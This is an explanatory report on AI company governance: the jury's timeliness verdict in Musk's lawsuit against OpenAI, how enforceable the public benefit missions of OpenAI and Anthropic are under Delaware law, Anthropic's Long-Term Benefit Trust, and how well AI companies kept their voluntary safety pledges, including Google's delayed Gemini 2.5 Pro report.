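The trial began on 27 April 2026, and the nine jurors heard more than 20 witnesses over 11 days. Their verdict was advisory, so the judge could disregard it. On 18 May they took less than two hours to agree unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that timeliness was the first question on the verdict form, so the jurors did not answer the others.

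Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict immediately. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that she said so much evidence supported it that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". The claim against Microsoft also failed. The judge had been hearing Musk's damages expert when the verdict arrived, and that hearing did not resume.

Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two years to sue for unjust enrichment, each counted from when he discovered, or should have discovered, the alleged wrong. The two cut-off dates in the table are counted back from when he filed his federal lawsuit.

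| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Musk suspects that he is being "swindled" and stops his quarterly gifts |
| August 2018 | Altman sends him draft terms for a for-profit subsidiary |
| March 2019 | Altman sends him a draft announcement, and OpenAI announces the subsidiary |
| July 2019 | Microsoft announces a $1 billion investment |
| September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment and writes publicly that OpenAI is "essentially captured by Microsoft" |
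| **5 August 2021** | **Cut-off for breach of charitable trust** |
| **5 August 2022** | **Cut-off for unjust enrichment** |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest another $10 billion |
| 5 August 2024 | Musk sues in federal court |

Musk argued that OpenAI had changed so gradually that he could not have understood what was happening until Microsoft's 2023 investment. Under that deal, the limit on Microsoft's return started at $60 billion and was to grow by 20% a year from 2025, doubling about every four years. Musk's side called OpenAI's profit cap illusory. He also had evidence that OpenAI had told him less than it could have. In March 2019 Altman wrote to him that investors "should never expect a profit". Nothing in the evidence before the judge in January suggested that Altman had told him how high the cap was or had mentioned OpenAI's transfer of nearly all the nonprofit's assets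 to the subsidiary.

The jurors did not say which event should have alerted Musk. His public comment of September 2020 must have been hard to explain away, since he made it almost a year before the first cut-off and it closely resembles what he later alleged in court.

Musk's best evidence of a promise was also evidence that he had sued too late. In September 2017 he told his co-founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay", because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for their startup. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. The exchange is good evidence that Musk cared about the condition and that Altman knew it, but it also shows that Musk already suspected his co-founders of planning a for-profit company nearly seven years before he sued.

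### A donor or a competitor?

Musk presented himself as a donor defending a charity. His lead lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. OpenAI said that Musk had given the money without conditions and had wanted control for himself. When his co-founders refused, he stopped funding OpenAI, and he sued only after it had succeeded and he had started a rival. Three weeks before the trial, OpenAI asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate him for anti-competitive behaviour, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

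There is evidence for both accounts. Musk insisted in 2017 that OpenAI remain philanthropic, and his co-founders reassured him. But he also proposed attaching it to his car company, Tesla, "as its cash cow", and in 2025 he led investors who tried to buy OpenAI's assets. Gonzalez Rogers noted that the bid weakened his claim that a conversion would do irreparable harm.

A charity that misuses a donation has breached its trust, whatever the motives of the person who sues. But Musk's motives left him without the attorney general's support and let OpenAI easily explain why he had waited to sue. Its lead lawyer, William Savitt, said that Musk had been "sitting on" his claims to use them as a weapon against a competitor.

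The jury found as a matter of fact that Musk knew or should have known enough to sue years earlier. It made no finding on whether there was a trust, whether OpenAI breached it or whether anyone was unjustly enriched. Both sides exaggerated what the verdict meant. Savitt told reporters that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts". Musk, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026), dismissed the verdict as a "calendar technicality" and insisted that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves.

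### What came out in court

The lawsuit revealed much more about OpenAI's early decisions. The most quoted documents are Brockman's private notes from 2017. After he and Altman had reassured Musk, Brockman wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they converted three months later "then it was a lie". He thought that converting without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". The judge wrote that the notes could be read as showing an intention to deceive. They could also be read as showing that Brockman was undecided, and no jury has ruled on which reading is right.

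Evidence about OpenAI's structure matters more to anyone who wants to enforce the charity's purpose. OpenAI's representative testified that in 2019 the company moved all the nonprofit's employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the subsidiary. The nonprofit would share in the remaining profits only after a cap "north of $250 billion" had been met. This supports the San Francisco Foundation's complaint that the nonprofit would receive little for the foreseeable future. It is also a good reason to ask how the valuer arrived at a value for the nonprofit's stake, though it doesn't disprove OpenAI's claim that the stake was worth as much as what the nonprofit gave up.

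In February 2022 Altman shared a restructuring plan with Microsoft, nearly three years before OpenAI proposed one in public. One aim was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". A US charity can lose its tax exemption if it benefits private interests too much, so the concern was presumably about tax law. In public, OpenAI mainly argued that it needed a simpler structure to raise money.

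In 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". The judge treated his doubts as evidence that Microsoft might have known of a breach.

Several witnesses called Altman dishonest, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Kolter's account of the models his committee had delayed also came from this trial. Such testimony is valuable because, unlike a blog post, it is given under oath and open to cross-examination.

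The trial also revealed more about the financial interests of OpenAI's leaders. In 2017 Brockman had asked himself in his notes what would take him to $1 billion. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* puts his wealth from OpenAI at about thirty times that. The list of Altman's outside investments also became public, and ten state attorneys general and EyesOnOpenAI soon took up executives' business ties.

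### What the outside briefs achieved

People who are not parties to a case can offer the judge a friend-of-the-court brief. Law360 lists one from Encode among the filings on Musk's request for an injunction. Delaware's attorney general also filed a brief, and the federal government filed a statement of interest. Judge Gonzalez Rogers did not mention any of these filings when she refused the injunction.

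Former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in April 2025, but the judge refused, writing that it contained "factual assertions" and did not help her with the legal questions. At that stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would amount to a legal claim, so new facts are of little use, even from well-informed people. The former employees who wrote to the attorneys general that month had more useful information to offer, because those officials were still gathering facts.

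Filing a brief also tied campaigners to Musk. His lawyer said that former employees and a coalition of labour and charitable groups had joined Musk in opposing the conversion, although the coalition had petitioned the attorney general separately (Fidelity, *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). Encode's brief had no visible effect on the ruling, but OpenAI later cited it to justify subpoenaing the group.

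### Where the appeal stands

Musk announced after the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder (2026). A losing party can usually appeal only once the whole case is over. Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims against him for unfair competition and interference with its business were still undecided, so Molo planned to ask Gonzalez Rogers for permission to appeal immediately. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of a Ninth Circuit decision.

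Musk's chances on appeal look poor, because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact and the judge thought the finding in this case had ample support. The legal scholars Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, expect the appeal to be decided on a narrow question, such as when a reasonable plaintiff should have realised that OpenAI had changed. Even if Musk won, he would probably get only a new trial, so a ruling on OpenAI's mission would still be a long way off.

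### Could another plaintiff do better?

The January 2026 ruling is encouraging for other donors, who gave most of the $137 million that OpenAI counts in cash donations. But other judges don't have to follow one trial judge's reading of California law, and OpenAI could challenge it in the appeal.

A new plaintiff would still have to prove that a trust existed. Someone who gave to OpenAI without attaching a condition probably made a general gift. A donor to a future AI nonprofit could avoid Musk's difficulties with a short written agreement that states the condition, requires notice of any change in structure, and specifies who gets the money if the charity breaks the agreement.

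Timing is harder to fix. In 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit was still in charge and investors' profits were capped, so a lawsuit might have looked premature. By 2023 the change was obvious, but a jury later found that Musk should have acted sooner. A donor can ask the charity to sign a tolling agreement, which pauses the deadline for suing while the two sides talk. If the charity refuses, the donor must choose between suing early on thin evidence and waiting and possibly losing the claim. OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring may have given donors a fresh claim with its own time limit, but they would have to show that it broke a condition of their gift and was not a later stage of the change that began in 2019.

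The lesson for directors is to sue before leaving the board. The self-dealing claim failed partly because Zilis, a director until March 2023, had left by the time she sued. *Turner* suggests that she could have continued the suit after losing her seat if she had filed it while still on the board. She would still have needed the attorney general as a party, and his claim to immunity suggests that a state court would be a better place to try.

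None of these rulings gives a right to sue to campaign groups that never donated to OpenAI. Murray and Andhov see the verdict as showing how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties. But campaigners can use the evidence from the trial. The California memorandum depends on OpenAI having told the attorney general the truth, so a group that found a trial exhibit contradicting what OpenAI told his office would have a much stronger complaint than any it could have made in 2025.

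## Can anyone enforce the mission of a public benefit corporation?

Musk's lawsuit was about OpenAI's duties as a charity. Since October 2025 a public benefit corporation (PBC) has run OpenAI's business, and Anthropic has been a PBC from the start, so campaigners also need to know whether anyone can enforce a PBC's mission. Members of the public can't enforce it. Shareholders who own enough stock can sue, but no court appears to have ordered a PBC to take its mission more seriously. OpenAI's mission is easier to enforce than Anthropic's, mainly because a charity still controls OpenAI.

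### What Delaware requires of directors

The rules are in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, eight short sections of the state's corporation law. Section 362 requires a PBC to name at least one public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. Almost any good effect on people other than the shareholders counts, so "the long-term benefit of humanity" easily qualifies.

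Section 365 requires directors to balance profit, the public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects, but it does not specify how much weight each should get. Directors could therefore give profit nine-tenths of the weight. They could also give each of the three a third, or give profit only a fifth, as Fried and Reiter (2026) point out in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*.

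Directors face a very lenient test when a shareholder challenges how they balanced competing interests. A director has done her duty if she informed herself, had no conflict of interest, and did not make a decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". In February 2026, Anthropic revised its safety policy so that it would no longer pause work on a dangerous model if a competitor had released one at least as good. A shareholder could argue that this put sales ahead of humanity. Anthropic could reply that a careful developer does humanity no good by falling behind. Many sensible people believe that, so the decision would meet the last condition even if they are wrong.

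Owning stock does not by itself count as a conflict of interest. Fried and Reiter cite a report that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders held about $7 billion of the company's stock in February 2026. Two of the seven were on the board in April. If those two had to choose between profit and the mission, a plaintiff would need to show more than their holdings to establish a conflict.

Even a shareholder who won would probably not collect damages from the directors. Delaware lets a company's certificate excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, and OpenAI's certificate does so. Under section 365, that protection can also cover a failure to balance, unless the director had a conflict or the certificate provides otherwise. The shareholder could still ask for an injunction, but lawyers who work for a share of the damages would have little reason to take the case.

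The people a PBC exists to benefit cannot sue to enforce its mission, because under section 365 directors owe nobody a duty "on account of any interest" in the public benefit. Without that rule, anyone could potentially sue a company that promised to benefit humanity. Charity law deals with the same problem by letting the attorney general sue on the public's behalf, but the PBC subchapter gives the attorney general no role. She could ask a court to revoke a PBC's charter for abuse of its powers, as Public Citizen pointed out in 2024, but that would be a drastic response to a badly balanced decision.

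A PBC must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. Section 366 requires the report to include facts as well as aims, but the directors choose both the objectives and the standards for measuring them. The company has to publish the report only if its certificate or bylaws require it. OpenAI went further and promised California a public report every year, although the first one seems to be late.

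### How much stock a plaintiff needs

Section 367 limits which shareholders can sue over the balance. In an unlisted company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares on the day they sue. In a company listed on a national exchange, they need 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Because 2% of a company worth more than $100 million is more than $2 million, the threshold for any large listed AI developer is $2 million.

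| Company | Value used | Minimum holding |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, unlisted | $852 billion, its valuation in June 2026 | About $17 billion |
| OpenAI, unlisted | $1.25 trillion, its target in December 2026 | $25 billion |
| OpenAI, if it lists | Either of these | $2 million |
| Anthropic, listed | $88.91 a share | $2 million, or about 22,500 shares |

Very few shareholders can reach the 2% threshold at OpenAI. At the time of the restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation held 26%, Microsoft held 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47%. A few of the biggest investors might qualify, but a campaigner with a few thousand dollars' worth of stock would not.

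A listing would cut the minimum by a factor of more than 8,000. Plaintiffs can pool their shares, so a hundred people with $20,000 each would have enough. A small pension fund would have enough alone, and some former employees might too. This is already possible at Anthropic. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company's shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November, just after it went public.

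Campaigners would still have to show that the directors were uninformed or conflicted, or that their decision was one no sensible person would approve. Shareholders who challenge directors usually sue on the company's behalf, in a derivative action. Delaware requires them to have owned stock when the directors made the decision, so campaigners would need to buy shares before any decision they want to challenge this way. Someone who first bought Anthropic shares in November could not bring a derivative action over the policy it revised in February.

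Listing would also make it easier for shareholders who care only about profit to sue. An investor who thought OpenAI had wasted money by delaying a model would need to hold the same $2 million in stock, and such investors probably far outnumber campaigners who own stock. The lenient test would protect the directors from that investor's lawsuit too.

OpenAI has not yet listed its shares on an exchange, and the 2% rule applies until it does. Stan reported in June 2026 that the company had filed confidentially for a listing. *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026) reports that its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff in August to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner. By 1 December the company was aiming for the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that it was first trying to raise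 up to $20 billion privately, having lowered its targets because investors were less interested than it had hoped.

### OpenAI's stricter certificate

On safety and security, OpenAI's certificate allows directors to consider only the mission, rather than balancing it against other interests. The attorneys general made this rule a condition of the restructuring. Anthropic's certificate has no equivalent.

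This should make a breach easier to prove. If an ordinary PBC's board shortened its safety tests to meet a launch date, it could say it had weighed everything and decided the launch mattered more. OpenAI's directors cannot use that defence, so minutes showing that they discussed lost revenue before approving shorter tests would be strong evidence against them.

It is less clear who could bring the case. Section 367 applies to lawsuits that enforce the balancing requirement, and a plaintiff with a small holding could argue that it doesn't cover a suit to enforce a ban on balancing. OpenAI could point to the start of the clause, which tells the board to consider only the mission "having considered the appropriate balance" of the three interests. The drafters presumably added those words to fit the rule into a statute that requires balancing. If a court read the clause as part of the balancing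 requirement, the plaintiff would need to hold 2% of the shares.

The Foundation has more than enough stock to sue, and it can replace the PBC's directors without going to court. But nine of its eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board, so they would have to vote to sue themselves. OpenAI differs from an ordinary PBC because the Foundation's directors owe charitable duties when they use these powers. The attorneys general can enforce those duties, so the public has someone to act for it, if only indirectly. Fried and Reiter doubt that the attorneys general have the will, means or political clout to enforce them, and think there is little anyone else could do if the attorneys general don't act.

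A listing would not necessarily weaken the Foundation's control. Under the current certificate, the Foundation keeps a majority of the votes in elections for directors as long as it owns at least one Class N share. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that these voting rights, and the Safety and Security Committee's contractual right to approve safety decisions, will survive the listing and any later rearrangement of the share classes. It also calls for the Foundation to publish any written approval of the listing.

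### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees, instead of being controlled by a charity. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the arrangement is meant to keep the trustees free of any financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors after consulting Anthropic. Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, was one of the first trustees.

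The trust's power comes from its Class T stock, which carries no right to profits. This stock generally lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed before listing.

Anthropic's trust may have less control than it seems to. In April 2026 it had chosen four of the company's seven directors, including Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder. Under the certificate that Fried and Reiter examined, some decisions could also require either the consent of a director chosen by preferred shareholders or the votes of 61% of the board, and four of seven directors is only 57%. The OpenAI Foundation can veto a merger or a change of mission, whereas Anthropic's trust had a right only to five days' notice of certain major transactions and no right to notice of a change to the public benefit.

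If the trustees neglected the mission, hardly anyone could take them to court. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a description of the trust by its legal advisers on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, says that the company can enforce the trust agreement, as can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough. It does not give the amount or the period. Because the trust is not charitable, it also falls outside the supervision that attorneys general usually have over charities. Enforcement is therefore left to the company and its shareholders, whom the trustees are supposed to keep in check.

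Under the original design, a large enough majority of shareholders could also amend the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic calls this a failsafe, and Fried and Reiter call it a "kill switch". The company did not publish the size of the majority required, although its advisers said it would grow over time. The forum post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything its shareholders disliked.

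Fried and Reiter are less worried. They expect investors to leave the trust alone if humanity is in danger, partly because removing it then would invite public criticism and perhaps government intervention. This is plausible for an obvious danger, but less reassuring when the trustees see a risk that investors don't, which is when an independent body would be most useful.

Anthropic's listing seems to have shifted power from outside investors to its founders. A single new share gives a company owned by the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, although the trust still elects its own directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which will run the company only once enough founders have left. The founders may well care more about the mission than a typical fund manager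 does. But if they changed their minds, the trust could stop them only as long as the employees didn't side with them.

### Leaving the form behind

Musk's company xAI dropped its public benefit status without needing a court or regulator to agree that the change was good for the public. It began in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, that state's version of a PBC. The change became public only in August 2025, when CNBC reported that xAI had given up the status by May 2024, within months of Musk's first lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission.

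Dropping PBC status is fairly easy in Delaware too. Until 2020, holders of two-thirds of the shares had to approve it. Now the ordinary rule for changing a certificate applies, so the board proposes the change and a majority of the voting shares must approve it. Someone who controls both the board and a majority of the votes can therefore drop the mission whenever they want.

OpenAI would find it harder to give up its public benefit status. Removing the public benefit from the PBC's certificate would change its mission, and a change of mission requires the Foundation's written approval and 21 days' notice to California's attorney general. At Anthropic, the founders have enough votes to approve an ordinary change to the certificate, but the board would have to propose it first. The trust elects most of the board, so this is an obstacle unless the founders and employees overrule the trust.

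A company can also change which state's corporate law governs it by reincorporating in another state. In June 2026 some investors urged OpenAI and Anthropic to stay in Delaware rather than follow SpaceX, which now owns xAI, to Texas. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Pushed to Stay in Delaware* (2026), they argued that Delaware's laws protect shareholders' access to the courts. Anthropic was still a Delaware corporation when it filed to list its shares.

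### Has any court enforced the duty?

Delaware created PBCs in 2013, and no court is known to have enforced the balancing duty. Fried and Reiter reported in May 2026 that the courts had not even given directors specific guidance on how to balance.

The ownership threshold can't be the whole explanation. Several PBCs are publicly traded, including the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva, so owning $2 million of stock would be enough to sue any of them. The lenient test and the lack of damages probably discourage more plaintiffs than the threshold does. Shareholders may also have had little to dispute, since profit seldom conflicts with the public interest as sharply in selling glasses as it might in building AI.

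Defenders of the form think its main use is to protect directors who put the mission first. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the legal scholar Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk offered so much money that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. A PBC's directors could have taken the public into account. Fried and Reiter similarly argue that managers of an ordinary company can get away with giving up some profit for the public good if they do it modestly or occasionally, whereas a PBC's managers can do it openly and on a large scale.

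This is a good argument for the public benefit corporation, because the leeway would protect a board that delayed a model at a cost of billions of dollars. But it would also protect a board that released the model. The political scientist Sarah Kreps, quoted in the same article, expects the real test to come if the public benefit "becomes costly".

Fried and Reiter worry about the opposite problem, that people who can overrule investors and answer to nobody may do too much. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that could protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. Unilever instead gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the OpenAI board's failed dismissal of Altman.

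These are only two cases, and neither arose from a PBC's balancing duty. Fried and Reiter's point about competition is harder to answer. If OpenAI gave up a profitable project because it was dangerous, a rival with no such mission could take it on, so even perfect enforcement at one or two companies might do the public little good.

The Ben & Jerry's dispute is still useful to campaigners because it reached the courts. The independent directors had specific powers under their deal with Unilever, and the two sides have fought three legal proceedings, one of them still ongoing in May 2026. The ice cream stayed on sale in Israel, but a PBC's mission is easier to defend if the company also gives someone independent a specific right to defend it.

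## Do AI companies keep the pledges they make to governments?

AI companies have kept some of their pledges to governments and clearly missed others, but many pledges are worded so loosely that outsiders can't tell whether they were kept. The pledges do not in themselves give anyone a right to sue, unlike a public benefit corporation's mission, so researchers, journalists and campaigners have done the checking. These groups have focused on the commitments companies made to the White House starting in July 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

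### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments. Companies would:

1. test their models by attacking them, known as red-teaming
2. share information about risks
3. protect their model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. label AI-generated audio and images
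6. report publicly on what their models can do
7. research risks to society
8. use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

Most of the later arguments are about the sixth commitment, "to publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports were supposed to include safety evaluations, but the commitment set no deadline for publishing the reports. The scope was also limited to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company that released the world's second-best model arguably didn't have to publish a report.

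At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK and South Korean governments announced. The text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required each company to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds in its framework.

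In the Seoul text, companies also promise to "publicly report model or system capabilities", again with no date. Under paragraph I, they are to assess a model's risks before deploying it and should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". Paragraph VIII commits them to explain "how, if at all, external actors" such as governments take part in assessing those risks.

### Scoring the White House commitments

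Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies that had signed the commitments by July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company gives only the staff who need it access to its model weights. A company earned a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on about 76% of the 480 decisions. The whole team settled the rest.

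OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which signed more than nine months after everyone else, came last with 13%. The average was 53%.

| Commitment | Average | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated content | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 71% | 100% | 86% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 75% | 50% | 100% |
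| Sharing information | 53% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 67% | 0% | 67% |
| Rewarding reports of flaws | 34% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | 67% | 67% | 33% |

The paper gives two averages for protecting model weights and two different scores for Palantir, a data analytics company. The lower average is correct if Palantir scored zero, and the higher if it received full marks. Protecting weights is the weakest area on either average. The high average for labelling overstates how well companies did, because half of them did not make models that produce audio or images, and most of that half received their points automatically.

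A company can score low without having broken a promise, because the companies never agreed to publish evidence of what they had done, except under the commitment on public reporting. A company might guard its model weights well and sensibly not disclose how. But secrecy doesn't excuse the eight companies that scored zero on rewards for reporting flaws, because a reward scheme is of little use if nobody has heard of it.

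The scoring could also be generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also did something that undermined them. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. The researchers thought the pledge to "protect children" was too vague for a stricter test.

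The scores also cannot show that the pledges changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the pledges better, though the group may instead have taken the pledges more seriously. Even without the pledges, many of these companies would have tested their models and described what the models could do, at least to help sell them.

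### Safety frameworks after Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is much easier to check, because it specified a document and a deadline. In February 2025 The Midas Project (2025), the watchdog that later organised an open letter to OpenAI, found that ten of the sixteen original signatories had left at least one part of the promise unfulfilled. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic.

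More companies signed later, bringing the total to twenty. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty had still not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that one of those three, Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai), still had no framework as of June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline.

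The other twelve signatories published safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

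These are harsh marks for a young industry, and the companies had not promised at Seoul to meet the standards of a nuclear plant. The Seoul text does, however, say that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. Stelling and colleagues found that thresholds often depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions, and that most companies used phrases like "may consider" for major decisions such as pausing development. An outsider would struggle to show that a company had broken such a framework.

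The promise not to deploy a model that is too dangerous has the same weakness, because each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. Several leading companies have since weakened their pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that there are still no standardised external audits of whether companies follow their frameworks.

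### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

The best-known dispute over these pledges began on 25 March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google said the model beat its rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins", but published no safety results with it.

Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, said on 3 April that the release was "experimental". Doshi said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card, a short document that usually describes such tests, when the model left the experimental stage. But TIME reports that Google had already rolled the model out to all its hundreds of millions of free users. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had broken its commitments by releasing the model without a safety report.

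The model card came out on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Kahn and Nolan, in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, quoted an AI governance expert who called the card "meager". On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with results of specific tests, which showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. The document mentioned outside testers but did not name them.

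Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, reports that Google published a longer account in late June. This roughly matched Google's commitment in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) to publish one detailed technical report for each family of models after general release.

On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive. The press counted 60 parliamentarians among the signatories, and PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, from both Houses of Parliament and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary. PauseAI volunteers had gathered support by emailing their MPs.

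The signatories accused Google of failing to honour the Seoul commitments and asked it for three things:

1. a definition of "deployment" that covers any model the public can use
2. a timeline for publishing safety reports on future models
3. the names of the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, with the dates of their tests.

A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments", including the Seoul ones. They said the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had examined Gemini 2.5, as had other outside testers. Google told TIME that these included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also said it gave the UK institute access only after the model's release on 25 March.

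### Did Google break its word?

The weakest charge against Google is that its report was late. Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text sets a deadline for publication, and Google did publish. Some people who care a lot about AI safety objected to the letter on these grounds, and they are right about the wording.

The usual answer is that a promise to report on a public release means reporting at about the time of the release, when people start using the model and most need the information. If Google had wanted an extra month, it could have said so when it signed. This is a reasonable account of what the governments probably expected. Still, a month's delay isn't outrageous, and a strict same-day rule might lead companies to rush their tests.

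The delay matters more as a clue to what Google had done before the release. Paragraph I of the Seoul text requires a company to assess a model's risks before deploying it. Google said it had run its tests by then, and no public evidence contradicts that, but in March the public had only Google's word for it. Calling the release "experimental" was a weak defence, because a model open to hundreds of millions of people has been deployed in any ordinary sense.

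Giving the UK institute late access probably did not breach the text of Google's Seoul commitment either. Companies only have to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and the only government specifically mentioned is a company's "home government", meaning the government of the country where it has its headquarters. Google DeepMind is based in London, but Google signed the commitment, and its home government is that of the US. Still, it is fair to say that Google ignored the point of the commitment, because a government institute can't do much to prevent a bad release if it tests a model after hundreds of millions of people can already use it.

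The charge on paragraph VIII is the strongest. *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, PauseAI's background document to the letter, distinguishes a breach of the spirit of paragraph I from an explicit breach of paragraph VIII. Google had promised to explain how outsiders took part in assessing risks, "if at all". It could have complied in one sentence, even by saying that no government had tested the model. When Fortune asked in April about the UK institute's role, Google did not answer, and it took until late August to say which outsiders had been involved. Failing to answer a direct question is hard to reconcile with a promise to explain, though Google could point out that paragraph VIII has no deadline and does not clearly require a separate explanation for each model.

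Musk's company xAI, another Seoul signatory, did worse than Google. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 and had published no safety report by the time of the letter. OpenAI released Deep Research in February 2025 and published its report 22 days later, the same time Google took to publish its model card. OpenAI also declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model". Whether the White House pledge covered GPT-4.1 depends on whether the "current" frontier means the frontier in July 2023 or one that moves as models improve.

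PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, said the group had concentrated on Google because it was nearby. That made sense for a campaign that depended on British politicians. Google also has a fairly good reputation for safety, so it may have more to lose than xAI from being caught breaking a pledge.

### Did the letter change anything?

Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) gives test results for each risk the company's framework covers. According to the newsletter thezvi, Google released the model card and safety results with the model this time. According to the report, outsiders tested an earlier, similar version, which suggests at least some testing took place before the release.

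The safety results did not identify all of these outsiders. In December, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) listed the same three testers Google had named to TIME, "and more". It announced a broader research agreement with the institute and said the institute had been testing Google's most capable models since November 2023. It did not promise the institute access before release or mention the letter.

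Google partly met the third demand by naming some testers, but it did not give the dates of their tests. It does not seem to have met the other two. Its one on-time publication is welcome, but Google did not provide the timeline the signatories asked for, so it could be late with the next model without breaking any new promise.

The letter was partly responsible for what Google disclosed in August. Google had not answered earlier questions about the UK institute, but it answered TIME, which had seen the letter before publication and was about to report that 60 parliamentarians were accusing the company of breaking a pledge.

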